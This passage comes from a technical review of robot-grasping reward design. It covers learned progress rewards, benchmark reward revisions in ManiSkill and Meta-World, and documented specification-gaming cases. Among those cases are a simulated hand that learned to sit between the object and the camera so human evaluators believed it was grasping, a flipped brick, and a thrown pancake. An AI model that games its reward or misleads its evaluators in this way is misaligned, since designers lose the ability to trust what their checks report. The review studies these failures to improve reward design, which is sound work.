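| Success only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer, a general reward model, fine-tuned | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

The trials are few, so a fall from 4 successes to 2 could easily be chance. But SARM2 had the best result on all three tasks.

### What a policy can still exploit

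Any mistake in the stage indicators carries over into the learned reward. In the DrS cabinet task, the code counts the handle as grasped whenever the door is open enough. The robot can therefore release the handle without losing reward, which avoids one kind of stalling. But a robot that opens the door without using the handle also gets full credit.

On cabinets with a single door, a robot could do this by kicking the side of the door. Mu and colleagues removed those cabinets from the task, noting that policies easily learned the kick even from a sparse reward. If the cabinets had stayed, the learned reward would probably have encouraged kicking, because the first-stage classifier would have treated kicks as attempts that got further and so rewarded the movements leading up to them. A hand-written reward term for approaching the handle would at least have kept drawing the gripper there.

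Later stages can correct some mistakes. For example, the pick-and-place indicator requires only light contact on both fingers, so a loose grip can pass. If the robot usually drops loosely gripped objects on the way to the goal, the next classifier will learn to give loose grips low scores.

A policy can also exploit states that were missing from the model's training data. Mu and colleagues compared DrS with ORIL, which learns a reward from a fixed set of recordings and never updates it with the policy's own attempts. Policies trained on ORIL's reward had no success on any of the three tasks. Mu and colleagues attribute this failure to the policies exploiting flaws in the reward.

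A frozen DrS reward can also be wrong about unfamiliar states, but because the simulator determines the stage, the classifier's error can change the reward by at most 0.67 per step and can't move the robot into a later stage. SARM has no such limit because it estimates the stage too. If it misclassified a shirt that still needed flattening as one being put in the corner, the score would jump from at most 0.35 to at least 0.90.

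ReWiND made a similar mistake in one T-shirt trial. The robot had nearly finished folding when it crumpled the shirt and then put it in the corner unfolded. ReWiND gave this "fake finish" a high score, while SARM's score reflected the failure.

SARM2's stage estimates were right 85% of the time on average across ten tasks, but only 58% of the time for putting away an umbrella. Its reward also barely changed or was noisy while the robot flattened crumpled shorts, because the model couldn't reliably detect whether each attempt had made the cloth flatter. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason the success rate stayed lower on that task.

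Two of the general-purpose models in the same study, including Robometer before fine-tuning, gave scores close to 1 early in the task. A policy trained on such a score gets little extra reward for finishing. Even after fine-tuning, Robometer's score often rose while the robot was visibly struggling.

### Training on failures

The most direct remedy is to show the model more failures. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward learned only from expert videos is prone to misspecification, so they train a policy on the first version of the reward, collect its poor attempts, and retrain the reward model on them. Software labels these attempts by checking how well the video matches the description of the current stage. If the match falls below a threshold set from the expert videos, the software labels the rest of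 the attempt as stuck in that stage.

For SARM2, people labelled about 100 attempts by the weakest policy. The labelling took two to three hours per task. In the whiteboard task, it exposed a bad grip that none of the demonstrations showed. The robot held the lower bar of the stand instead of the top corner of the board, so the board tilted and sprang back with each wipe. The board still got cleaner, so a reward based only on progress would have encouraged this grip. The labellers gave segments with the grip zero reward, and the policy stopped using it after further training.

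*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong et al., 2026) generated failures automatically in simulation. It divided manipulation into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and then disrupted particular phases. Turning off collision avoidance made the arm hit things, shifting the grasp target made the fingers miss the object, and random rotations during transport made the gripper drop it. In these failures, the labelled progress rises until the mistake and then falls. The dataset, which also included recordings from other sources, had about 27,000 attempts.

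On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 without the failures and 0.230 for the best existing model. On DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings, its error was 0.259, while the other models' errors were 0.48 or higher. An error of 0.259 is still large, because answering 0.5 every time would give an average error of 0.25 if true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

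The model also guided reaching poorly. In one simulated test, the robot repeatedly chose the highest-scoring of 28 small actions. Its closest approach to the object averaged 0.229, presumably in metres, compared with 0.267 for the next-best model. A simple distance term would have brought the gripper much closer, though computing it requires the object's position.

Fang and colleagues got better results when they combined the model with a separate signal for task completion. On a real arm, adding the learned reward raised the number of successes in 10 trials from 6 to 8 for stacking cups and from 4 to 7 for putting a ball in a basket. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

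In those trials, the robot's reward at each step was the predicted progress minus 1, much like the subtraction in *HACMan++*. The last step of a successful attempt had no deduction. But if the model wrongly predicted a progress of 1 for an unfinished task, the robot would receive no penalty for waiting, and the reward for the final step would be its only remaining incentive to finish.

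## Documented cases of grasping and stacking rewards being gamed

Some of the exploits described so far have only been calculated from a formula, but others have happened in practice. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the reward as written but not the task the designer meant. The table lists five well-known cases involving robot arms or hands.

| Case | What went wrong | First-hand record |
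|---|---|---|
| An arm flips a brick instead of lifting it | Wrong measurement point | Research paper with a video, 2017 |
| An arm moves the table instead of the block | Missing condition | A user's bug report, 2018 |
| An arm throws a pancake that it should keep in the pan | Missing condition | The developer's project page, 2018 |
| A hand only appears to grasp an object | Fooled observer | The researchers' blog post, 2017 |
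| An arm with a disabled gripper picks up a box | Fault in the simulator or hardware | Collection of first-hand accounts, 2018 |

### The flipped brick

In one failure from the Lego stacking study, the arm collected the grasp reward by flipping the brick over. The reward was 0.25 per step whenever the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. Popov and colleagues saw no need for a separate grasp check because they thought this height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", but the software had measured the height from "the wrong reference point on the brick".

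A simulator usually stores an object's rotation and the position of a single point fixed to the object. If the point is on the underside of a brick, turning the brick over raises the point by roughly the brick's height, even though the brick is still on the table.

The paper mentions the flip in part of one sentence and shows it in a video clip. It doesn't report how many policies learned to flip the brick, how the researchers noticed, or what they changed. They probably noticed by watching the arm, since flipping the brick earns the same 0.25 as lifting it and the two can't be distinguished from the return.

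Most people know the story from a later retelling in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), which says the robot earned reward "for the height of the bottom face of the red block". This wording suggests that a higher brick earned more. But *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna compiled, says the robot was rewarded when the bottom face passed a threshold, which matches the paper. A co-author of the article later confirmed to a reader that the reward was a fixed amount above 3 cm and that the wording was misleading.

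The next table shows why the difference matters. It assumes that the two versions give the same reward at 3 cm.

| Height of the underside | Fixed reward above 3 cm | Reward proportional to height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (brick flat on the table) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cm (brick tipped or flipped) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 cm (brick held in the air) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

With a proportional reward, lifting the brick to 10 cm would earn more than three times as much as flipping it. An arm that flipped the brick would be stuck at a poor solution, but more exploration might get it out. With the fixed reward, flipping earns as much as lifting and is probably easier. More training can't fix that as long as the arm hasn't discovered the rewards for carrying and stacking, so the designer has to change the test.

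The article also says that the reward applied "when it is not touching the block", where "it" is presumably the robot. Under that condition, a robot holding the brick in the air would earn nothing, which would be strange for what Popov and colleagues call a grasping reward. They list no such condition, and their account is more reliable because they designed the reward.

The geometry is still a little puzzling. A real Duplo brick turned upside down rests on its studs, with its underside only about 2.4 cm above the table, which is short of 3 cm. The simulated brick may have been larger than a real one, or the arm may have left it in another position, such as standing on end. A brick with two rows of four studs is about 6.4 cm long, so in that position the middle of its underside is at 3.2 cm.

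When the brick stands on end, its centre is also at 3.2 cm. So moving the reference point from the underside to the centre would stop a simple flip, but might not stop the arm from standing the brick on end. A threshold of about 7.5 cm would rule out every position in which the brick rests on the table, whichever point the software used. But the arm would then lose the grasp reward as it lowered the brick onto the stack, which makes stalling more likely. A grasp check avoids both problems.

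The mistake may also have affected the next stage, which rewarded the arm for carrying the brick only "while grasped". If the software used the same height test to decide whether the brick was grasped, an arm could have earned this reward with a flipped brick, and earned more by sliding it towards the other one.

### Conditions missing from the reward

In FetchPush, a simulated task introduced in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an arm has to move a box to a target position on a table, with its fingers locked so that it can't grasp. Policies usually learn a mixture of pushing and rolling. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a user named Chopra reported in 2018 that an arm had moved the table instead.

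The arm was training with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the outcome reached as the goal. This method works with a sparse reward, the default in these tasks. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the reward as −1 at every step until the goal is reached and 0 after that. The Farama Foundation's documentation for a later version of FetchPush counts the goal as reached when the box is within 5 cm of the target.

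This test doesn't check whether the table has moved. If the target stays at a fixed place in the room, an arm can bring the box to it by shoving the table instead of sliding the box across the surface. A sparse reward can therefore be gamed if its success condition can be met without doing the intended task. The task's dense reward, the negative distance from box to target, has the same flaw because it uses the same two positions.

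The designer could fix the table in place or measure the target's position relative to the table. The list doesn't record which change, if any, the designer made. The evidence is thin because the entry is a single sentence that refers to a bug report.

The pancake case has a fuller record, written by the developer. The project's aim was a simulated arm that could make pancakes, and the first job was to keep one in the pan. The arm earned a small reward for every frame of the simulation, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. The arm learned to fling the pancake as far as it could. (The list has it thrown as high as possible, which is close but not what the developer wrote.)

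As a hypothetical example of how a policy could end up there, suppose the pan is 1 metre above the floor and the arm earns 1 point per frame at 50 frames per second.

| Behaviour | Time before the pancake lands | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the pancake slide off | 0.45 seconds | 23 |
| Throwing it to a height of 3 metres | 1.42 seconds | 71 |
| Keeping it in the pan for 20 seconds | – | 1,000 |

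Keeping the pancake in the pan earns by far the most reward, as the developer also pointed out, but the policy learned to throw it instead. An untrained arm jerks around, and each slightly harder throw earns a little more than the last, whereas balancing the pancake takes several coordinated movements before it earns anything extra.

The developer then added a reward for keeping the pancake close to the centre of the pan. After that, the arm kept it there until the end of the session, although its movements were very jittery.

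The same developer built a second robot that had to bring butter to a plate. Reaching the plate earned 2 points and ended the session, while each frame spent near it earned a smaller reward. At first the per-frame reward was too large, so the robot stopped just short of the plate to keep collecting it. This is the same exploit calculated earlier for SAPIEN's lifting task.

The developer solved this by rebalancing the reward. In the final version, the closeness score has a weight of 0.075 and each frame carries a penalty of 0.05. If the score can reach 1, waiting beside the plate still earns a net 0.025 per frame, so 80 frames of waiting earn as much as delivering the butter. The robot reportedly performed well anyway, but longer sessions could bring the problem back.

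A policy can also learn to avoid touching the object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, describes a reward for copying recorded human grasps. The reward multiplies scores for the body's motion, the object's motion, the spatial relations between body and object, and the contacts between them. The contact score is meant to keep the policy from learning to avoid the object. A policy probably learns this because a clumsy touch knocks the object off its recorded path, which lowers the product.

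### Fooled observers

The hand that only appeared to grasp an object was trained on a reward learned from human choices rather than written by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two short video clips of the robot and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal. A model learns a reward that explains these choices, the policy trains on that reward, and the person compares new clips.

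A simulated hand trained to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, points out that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle.

A single camera shows an object's direction more clearly than its distance. If a ball is 1 metre from the camera and the hand is 10 cm closer, the hand looks only about 11% larger than it would at the ball. An evaluator who doesn't know exactly how large the hand should look could easily miss the difference.

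The evaluators only had to choose the better of two clips. A hand that seems to touch the object looks better than one off to the side, so they could prefer that clip without believing that the hand was holding the object. Their choices worked like a distance term that ignored depth. Training moved the policy towards whatever they preferred, and this doesn't require the policy to have represented their beliefs or tried to mislead them.

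OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so evaluators could judge depth. A second camera should also work. The simulator could have checked for contact directly, but the purpose of the experiment was to learn a task without writing a reward for it.

This case is well documented because the researchers described both the behaviour and the fix themselves and included an animation. They don't report how many training runs ended this way or how many comparisons it took to correct the behaviour.

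A robot can also game a reward that comes from an image classifier. In a 2019 case that *Specification Gaming Examples* credits to Singh, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the probability of success estimated by a classifier trained on images of the goal. The robot found an odd arm position that the classifier rated 1.0, although the object wasn't on the marker. The training images hadn't included failures of that kind.

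### The disabled gripper and other physical surprises

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes the case of the disabled gripper. Ecarlat and colleagues wanted to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to a set of controllers and keeps the useful ones, building up a large and varied collection rather than searching for a single best one.

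In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box around, but the algorithm found another way to grasp it. The arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the gripper in close and then swept it quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers open around the box, and they held it firmly enough for the arm to carry it to many other positions.

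Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, because the box really did move to all those places, so the score was accurate. The experimenters had wrongly assumed that a gripper without working motors couldn't grasp. Lehman and colleagues group the case with exploits of faults in simulators and hardware. Their collection consists of fact-checked first-hand accounts, and this one includes a sequence of pictures and a video but no mention of a fix.

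The collection gives a clearer account of how researchers noticed the problem in another case. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, learning took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was disabled. The arm reached distant targets by slowly turning its elbow away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. A success rate alone might not have revealed the bug.

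Other exploits depend on errors in simulated physics. A simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and between two steps one object can sink into another. The software then pushes them apart. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft robots that travelled by sinking slightly into the ground and letting the correcting force push them out and along. The researchers stopped this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, setting a minimum body size and adjusting the time step.

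Robot fingers could do something similar. A fingertip moving at 1 metre per second covers 1 cm in a 10-millisecond time step, so it could be well inside a small cube before the simulator detects the contact. The correction might then throw the cube into the air, which would increase a reward based only on height. This is an inference from how the software works, not a reported grasping case.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports that policies that learn to grasp objects from a tabletop in simulation often exploit unrealistic friction and then fail on a real hand. The researchers, who were training a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, replaced the tabletop task with one in which the hand catches the object. This may help because the hand can no longer press or drag the object against the table.

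A policy can learn too weak a grip if the simulator overestimates friction. Two fingers can hold an object if twice the friction coefficient times the force of each finger is at least the object's weight. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 1, each finger has to press on a 100-gram object with at least 0.49 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.3, each has to press with at least 1.6 newtons. A policy that learned to press with 0.6 newtons would always drop the real object, even though it always held the simulated one, and the problem would not show up in any reward term.

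*ConCent* (2026) reports that policies for tasks with a lot of contact often exploit unrealistic kinds of contact during training. Its method adjusts the simulated contacts to match one demonstration on a real robot, then restricts the policy to contacts of that kind. In a pick-and-insert task, the resulting policies transferred to the real robot more reliably than policies trained without the restriction.

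*Real-IKEA* (2026) instead tries to make the simulated furniture more accurate, with realistic handle shapes and calibrated resistance on its drawers. It aims to get policies out of what it calls the "friction trap", which apparently means pulling a handle by friction when the fingers could hook behind it.

These three papers are useful evidence that designers still run into the problem, but they describe a general tendency rather than a single, closely documented incident like the flipped brick.

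Some exploits may go unseen because researchers don't measure them. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, studies that train hands to copy human motion rarely check how far the fingers sink into the object while the trained policy is running. Those that do check for penetration usually check the human recording beforehand instead. Omnigrasp reports a grasp success rate of 94.6% but openly omits penetration measurements. Its grasps may be realistic, but the success rate alone can't establish that. The survey recommends a reporting format that includes the maximum penetration depth and the share of frames in which penetration exceeds 2 mm.

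### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

People collect these cases because they are striking. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's introduction to the list, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This rule is sensible for a list of examples, but it leaves out many of the failures that matter most in grasping. An arm that hovers beside a cube for a whole episode just looks as if it hasn't learned much yet, and it is less striking to watch than one that flips a brick.

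The list also can't show how common any exploit is, because nobody recorded how many similar training runs went well. The collections aren't independent, so a case that appears in four places still counts only once. Krakovna's list takes the disabled-gripper case from Lehman and colleagues, and *AI Finds A Way* retells OpenAI's grasping case.

The cases also can't be used to estimate how common each cause is. Missing conditions account for two of the five cases in the first table, but their share of all failures may not be 40%. A simulator fault may be harder to recognise than a flipped brick, and a designer who finds a missing condition on the first day may add it without reporting it.

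A reward's failure rate would also depend on the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. A reward that seemed safe in 2017 could therefore fail, unchanged, with a newer algorithm.

To estimate how often a reward is gamed, researchers would have to train many policies on it, watch what each one does and report the failures along with the successes. Ten runs, the number Popov and colleagues used for each reward, would be enough to catch a common exploit but not a rare one. If none of the ten flipped the brick, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 runs without a flip.

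## How benchmark suites write these rewards, and what changes when they are revised

Many researchers who train policies in simulation use a reward from a benchmark suite instead of writing their own. A suite is a collection of ready-made tasks, each of which usually comes with a robot, objects, a success test and a dense reward. Sharing tasks makes algorithms easier to compare, but a flaw in a shared reward affects every result based on it. For example, Mu and colleagues compared their learned reward with the hand-written one in ManiSkill. Their reward would have looked better if the hand-written one had been worse.

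A suite's reward can affect research that uses no reward. As Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*, the third version of ManiSkill includes demonstrations for imitation learning. For the easier tasks, some of these come from policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy that copies them would also copy any habit the reward encouraged.

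### The PickCube reward in ManiSkill

In ManiSkill's PickCube task, an arm has 50 steps to grasp a cube and bring it to a goal position. The table gives the full reward, where d is the distance from the pinch point to the cube and D is the distance from the cube to the goal, both in metres, and v is the combined speed of the arm's joints in radians per second.

| Term | Reward per step | When it applies |
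|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 1 − tanh(5d) | Always |
| Grasping | 1 | The grasp check passes |
| Placing | 1 − tanh(5D) | The grasp check passes |
| Stillness | 1 − tanh(5v) | The cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal |
| Success | 5, replacing all the other terms | The cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm is nearly still |

The function `is_grasping` checks for a grasp by testing contact forces. The policy receives the result as part of its observation, which therefore indicates when the grasping and placing terms apply. By default, the software divides the total reward by 5.

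If the cube starts 20 cm from the goal, the main behaviours earn the following.

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering, open fingers around the cube | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gripping the cube where it lies | 2.24 | 45% |
| Holding it halfway to the goal | 2.54 | 51% |
| Holding it 3 cm from the goal | 2.85 | 57% |
| Success | 5.00 | 100% |

Hovering earns less than half the share it earns in robosuite's Lift task, and every later stage earns more than the one before.

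The stillness term can never reach its apparent maximum of 1, because the flat reward of 5 replaces it once the arm counts as still, which happens when its joints move at less than 0.2 radians per second. Just above that speed the term is at most 0.24, and at 0.5 radians per second it is only about 0.01. It therefore encourages slowing down only when the arm is already moving slowly.

The success test does not require a grasp, so the arm can push the cube to a goal near the table. The goal's height is random, between the height of a cube resting on the table and 30 cm above that. In about 8% of episodes (2.5 cm of the 30 cm range), the goal is low enough for a cube on the table to count as placed, so a policy that never lifted anything could succeed in up to that share of episodes. In roughly 1 episode in 400, the cube starts close enough to the goal to count as placed.

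The reward does little to encourage pushing, though. The placing term applies only while the gripper holds the cube, so pushing the cube closer earns nothing until it reaches the goal. Most goals also require a lift, so the missing grasp check hardly affects a policy with a high success rate. It matters more for low scores, since a success rate of 5% doesn't show that the arm has lifted the cube even once. Adding the check to the success test would fix this.

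A bigger problem can arise from the way episodes end. According to ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*, the simulator signals the end of an episode when the task succeeds. A training program can stop at that signal or continue for all 50 steps. The table compares these two options for an arm with 30 steps left and a discount of 0.99.

| What the arm does | Episode ends at success | Episode always runs 50 steps |
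|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task now | 5 | 130 |
| Holds the cube 3 cm from the goal | 74 | 74 |

If success ends the episode, the best policy is to wait just outside the goal, as in SAPIEN's lifting task. Two papers could therefore use the same PickCube code but give their policies opposite incentives, depending on whether success ends the episode.

### Meta-World's first reward

Meta-World is the best-documented case of a suite changing its rewards. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) introduced it to test whether a robot can learn many tasks at once or adapt quickly to new ones. It has 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer, hammering a nail and putting a puck on a shelf.

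Its first set of rewards came from a single script. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, trace it to a task in which the arm carries a puck over a wall. The reward led the arm through six steps:

1. Move above the object and open the gripper.
2. Move down to the object.
3. Close the gripper, and record that this has happened so that it stays closed.
4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
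5. Move above the goal.
6. Move down to the goal.

For each of the other tasks, the designers removed the steps it didn't need. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but on others a policy could maximize the reward without reaching a high success rate. Because of the record in step 3, the reward depended on earlier events as well as the current state. For picking and placing, the reward started slightly below zero and reached about 1,200 per step at success.

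### Meta-World's second reward

The Meta-World team replaced all 50 rewards in 2021. McLean and colleagues list four aims for the new ones:

- **Learnable.** PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, should reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps.
- **Minimally opinionated.** The reward shouldn't produce movements that the success condition doesn't call for, such as rising to avoid an obstacle.
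- **Similar in scale.** Rewards should differ as little as possible in size between tasks.
- **Dependent only on the current state.** Earlier states and hidden variables shouldn't affect the reward.

The new rewards use fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. Each condition gets a score between 0 and 1. An object within 5 cm of its target, for instance, scores 1. Farther away, the score is

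1/(1 + 9u²)

where u is the distance beyond the 5 cm limit, divided by a margin. (The formula printed in the paper by Yu and colleagues appears to contain an extra −1. This is the standard form of the curve.) In the pick-and-place task, the margin is the distance between the object and its target at the start of the episode. An object that starts 30 cm away scores 0.14 there, 0.5 at 15 cm and 0.8 at 10 cm.

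Using the starting distance as the margin gives the policy useful guidance from the beginning of the episode. At 30 cm, moving the object one centimetre closer adds about 0.01 to this score, nearly ten times what it would add to 1 − tanh(10d).

To require two conditions at once, the rewards combine their scores with the Hamacher product:

H(a, b) = ab/(a + b − ab)

If both scores are 0, the result is 0. With a = b = 0.5, it is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. The table compares it with ordinary multiplication.

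| First score | Second score | Ordinary product | Hamacher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Like ordinary multiplication, the Hamacher product gives zero if either condition fails completely, and a condition that is fully met has no effect on the result. The two methods differ most, proportionally, when both scores are low, as they often are early in training. If both scores are 0.1, raising one to 0.2 adds 0.019 to the Hamacher product but 0.01 to the ordinary product. Combining four scores of 0.5 gives 0.2 with the Hamacher product and 0.06 with the ordinary one.

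The pick-and-place reward includes the Hamacher product of two scores. One measures how well the fingers enclose the object, and the other measures how close the object is to its target. The enclosure score rises to 0.5 as the open fingers move into position on either side of the object. Once they are almost exactly in place, closing them can add another 0.5.

If the robot is holding the object off the table, it also gets 1 plus five times the target score. The object counts as held if the pinch point is within 2 cm of it, it has been raised more than 1 cm, and the fingers meet a further condition. Once the object is within 5 cm of its target, the reward is a flat 10.

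For an object that starts 20 cm from its target, and a gripper that closes with full effort, the formula gives these values.

| Behaviour | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Open fingers around the object | 0.14 |
| Gripping the object on the table | 0.16 |
| Holding it just off the table, still 20 cm away | 2.0 |
| Holding it 10 cm from the target | 4.8 |
| Holding it 6 cm from the target | 6.9 |
| Object within 5 cm of the target | 10 |

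Hovering earns only 1.4% of the maximum, so a policy risks little reward by attempting a grasp. Closing the fingers adds 0.02, but then lifting the object slightly adds almost 2.

As in PickCube, the highest reward doesn't require a grasp. An object that rolled or slid to within 5 cm of its target would also earn 10. The success test is looser and only requires the object to be within 7 cm. The updated paper by Yu and colleagues lists the success tests for all 50 tasks, and only two require the robot to be holding something. In those two, the arm pushes or pulls a container with a stick.

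The rewards met most of the four aims. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The tasks also share a maximum reward of 10, which the designers found worked significantly better than a maximum of 1. ManiSkill's tutorial instead recommends dividing the reward by its maximum, because this tends to make learning easier. Both could be right, since the best scale depends on the algorithm and its settings.

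The other two aims were harder to meet. In the task of carrying an object over a wall, the arm still gets reward for passing through a chosen point above the wall, although the success test doesn't require that route. The margin also makes the reward depend on where the object started, which the policy can't observe later in the episode. An object 15 cm from its target scores 0.50 if it started 30 cm away but 0.31 if it started 20 cm away. This probably does little harm, because moving closer raises the score in both cases.

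### Comparing results from different rewards

In a launch note, the Meta-World developers said they had redesigned every reward. One reason was that when an algorithm failed on the old version, users couldn't tell whether the individual tasks were too hard or the algorithm was bad at learning many tasks together. The developers also advised researchers to rerun older methods instead of copying published results.

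In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) explained that their results for existing methods differed from those in the original Meta-World paper because the reward had changed. They added that Meta-World's developers had rewritten many of the rewards after users reported problems.

But the new rewards had replaced the old ones under the same benchmark name, and other papers compared results from the two versions as if they were equivalent. To measure the effect, McLean and colleagues trained several methods on both versions. The table shows success rates for three designs that train one policy on many tasks. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

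| Method | Tasks | Published | Version 1, re-run | Version 2, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 10 | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 10 | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 10 | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| Soft Modularization | 50 | 61.0% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 50 | 57.3% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 50 | 72.9% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

The published result for Soft Modularization used version 1 of the reward, while those for PaCo and MOORE used version 2. This made MOORE appear 17 percentage points better than Soft Modularization on ten tasks. When both methods trained on version 2, Soft Modularization was ahead by almost 2 points, so the apparent improvement came largely from version 2's easier reward.

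The change in reward affected PaCo even more, whose success rate on ten tasks was 26.2% with version 1 and 73.6% with version 2. The differences between methods within version 2 are all much smaller.

Each re-run figure combines ten training runs with different random seeds. McLean and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one unusually good or bad run has little effect. They tested each policy in 50 episodes per task.

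Some of the table's figures are uncertain because the paper reports different values elsewhere. The table lists PaCo's published result on ten tasks as 85.4%, but it is 71.6% elsewhere. MOORE's re-run result on 50 tasks with version 2 is 65.3% in the table and 72.0% elsewhere. At 72.0%, MOORE would be about 6 points ahead of Soft Modularization on 50 tasks. The comparison on ten tasks doesn't have this problem.

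The settings may also have favoured one version. McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, so PaCo trained on version 1 with settings chosen for version 2, and better settings might have raised its 26.2%. The settings can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Soft Modularization used settings chosen for version 1 and still did better on version 2.

### Why the first version was harder to learn

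McLean and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to errors in the Q-values, the methods' estimates of future reward. With a discount of 0.99, a policy that earns 1,200 per step under version 1 has a discounted return of up to 120,000, while one that earns 10 per step under version 2 has a return of up to 1,000. A 1% error at these limits is therefore 1,200 under version 1 and 10 under version 2.

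Training typically reduces the square of this error, which makes the gap 14,400 to 1. If one network learns several tasks whose rewards differ this much in size, the tasks with large rewards can dominate training, and the network may hardly improve on the others.

In their experiment, a standard method trained on ten tasks had a much lower Q-value error and a higher success rate with version 2 than with version 1. The lower error is weak evidence on its own, because dividing every reward by 120 would reduce the squared error by a factor of 14,400 even if the estimates were no better in relative terms. The two versions' rewards also differ in shape. Training on version 1 with its rewards scaled down would show how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

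Results for two other methods, designed to adapt quickly to new tasks, also suggest that the size of the rewards matters. MAML did about equally well with both versions. McLean and colleagues' implementation of MAML calculates a new linear estimate of future reward at each update, so large rewards cause few problems. RL², which feeds the raw reward into the policy, did much worse with version 1. Success rates were modest overall, however, which makes any effect of the reward's shape harder to detect.

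### Keeping versions apart

McLean and colleagues restored Meta-World's first set of rewards and made it available alongside the second, rather than writing a third. Users choose between them with the `reward_func_version` setting, described in Meta-World's *Reward Functions*. Researchers can now reproduce an old result with its original rewards or test a new method on both sets.

According to the documentation, results for tasks ending in "-v1" use the first reward and results for tasks ending in "-v2" use the second. Current task names end in "-v3", but there is no third reward, so a name such as "reach-v3" doesn't identify the reward used. A paper needs to state the reward setting as well.

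ManiSkill similarly lets users choose between the dense reward, that reward divided by its maximum, and a sparse reward. The sparse version gives 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. For PickCube, switching between the two dense versions changes every return by a factor of five but leaves the best policy the same. Success rates are safer than returns to compare across such settings, as long as the success test hasn't changed.

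Adding a reward under a new name causes fewer problems than replacing one. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics tasks list new sparse-reward variants of tasks for the Adroit hand, a simulated five-fingered hand. The original rewards are still available, so earlier results remain comparable.

A policy's results can also change when the reward formula stays the same. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of mani-skill*, ManiSkill version 3.0.0b20 fixed collision shapes that the software had generated incorrectly for some jointed objects. Collision shapes determine where a finger makes contact, so the fix could affect how easily a gripper grasps a handle.

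Giving the exact software release accounts for both this kind of change and changes to the reward. EnvPool's *MetaWorld*, a faster re-implementation of the suite, is documented as following release 3.0.0 of the original code. A paper reporting a grasping result would also need to state the reward setting and whether success ends the episode.

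## Rewards for grasping with many fingers

Most of the gripper rewards described so far need only one distance and one grasp check, because two fingers close along a single line.

A robot hand has no single closing direction. The LEAP and Allegro hands have 16 joints, and the Adroit hand has 24. A hand can pinch a pen, wrap around a bottle or hold a bowl by its rim, each with different fingers in different places. Five fingertips allow 26 combinations of two or more contacts, before counting the palm and the other finger segments. The palm can be the same distance from a cup whether the fingers surround the cup or form a fist beside it. A contact test that any single finger can pass gives the same result for a firm grip and a light touch from the little finger.

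Recent rewards for hands therefore combine several distances with several contacts. Most also set a condition for the lifting reward, and some penalize pressing too hard.

### Distances from several fingers

The simplest approach is to add up the distances. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DexGrasp-Zero*, trained one policy to control four hands and tested it on two others. Their distance term is −0.3 times the sum of the distances from each segment of the hand to the nearest point on the object's surface. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETac*, trained a simulated Shadow Hand to grasp objects by touch, without vision. Their reward subtracts both the distance from the base of the hand to the object and 0.8 times the sum of the distances from the fingertips to the object.

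In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a LEAP hand to hold a block with some fingers and do a second task with the others. Their reward term averages e^(−20d) over the palm and the fingers that should hold the block.

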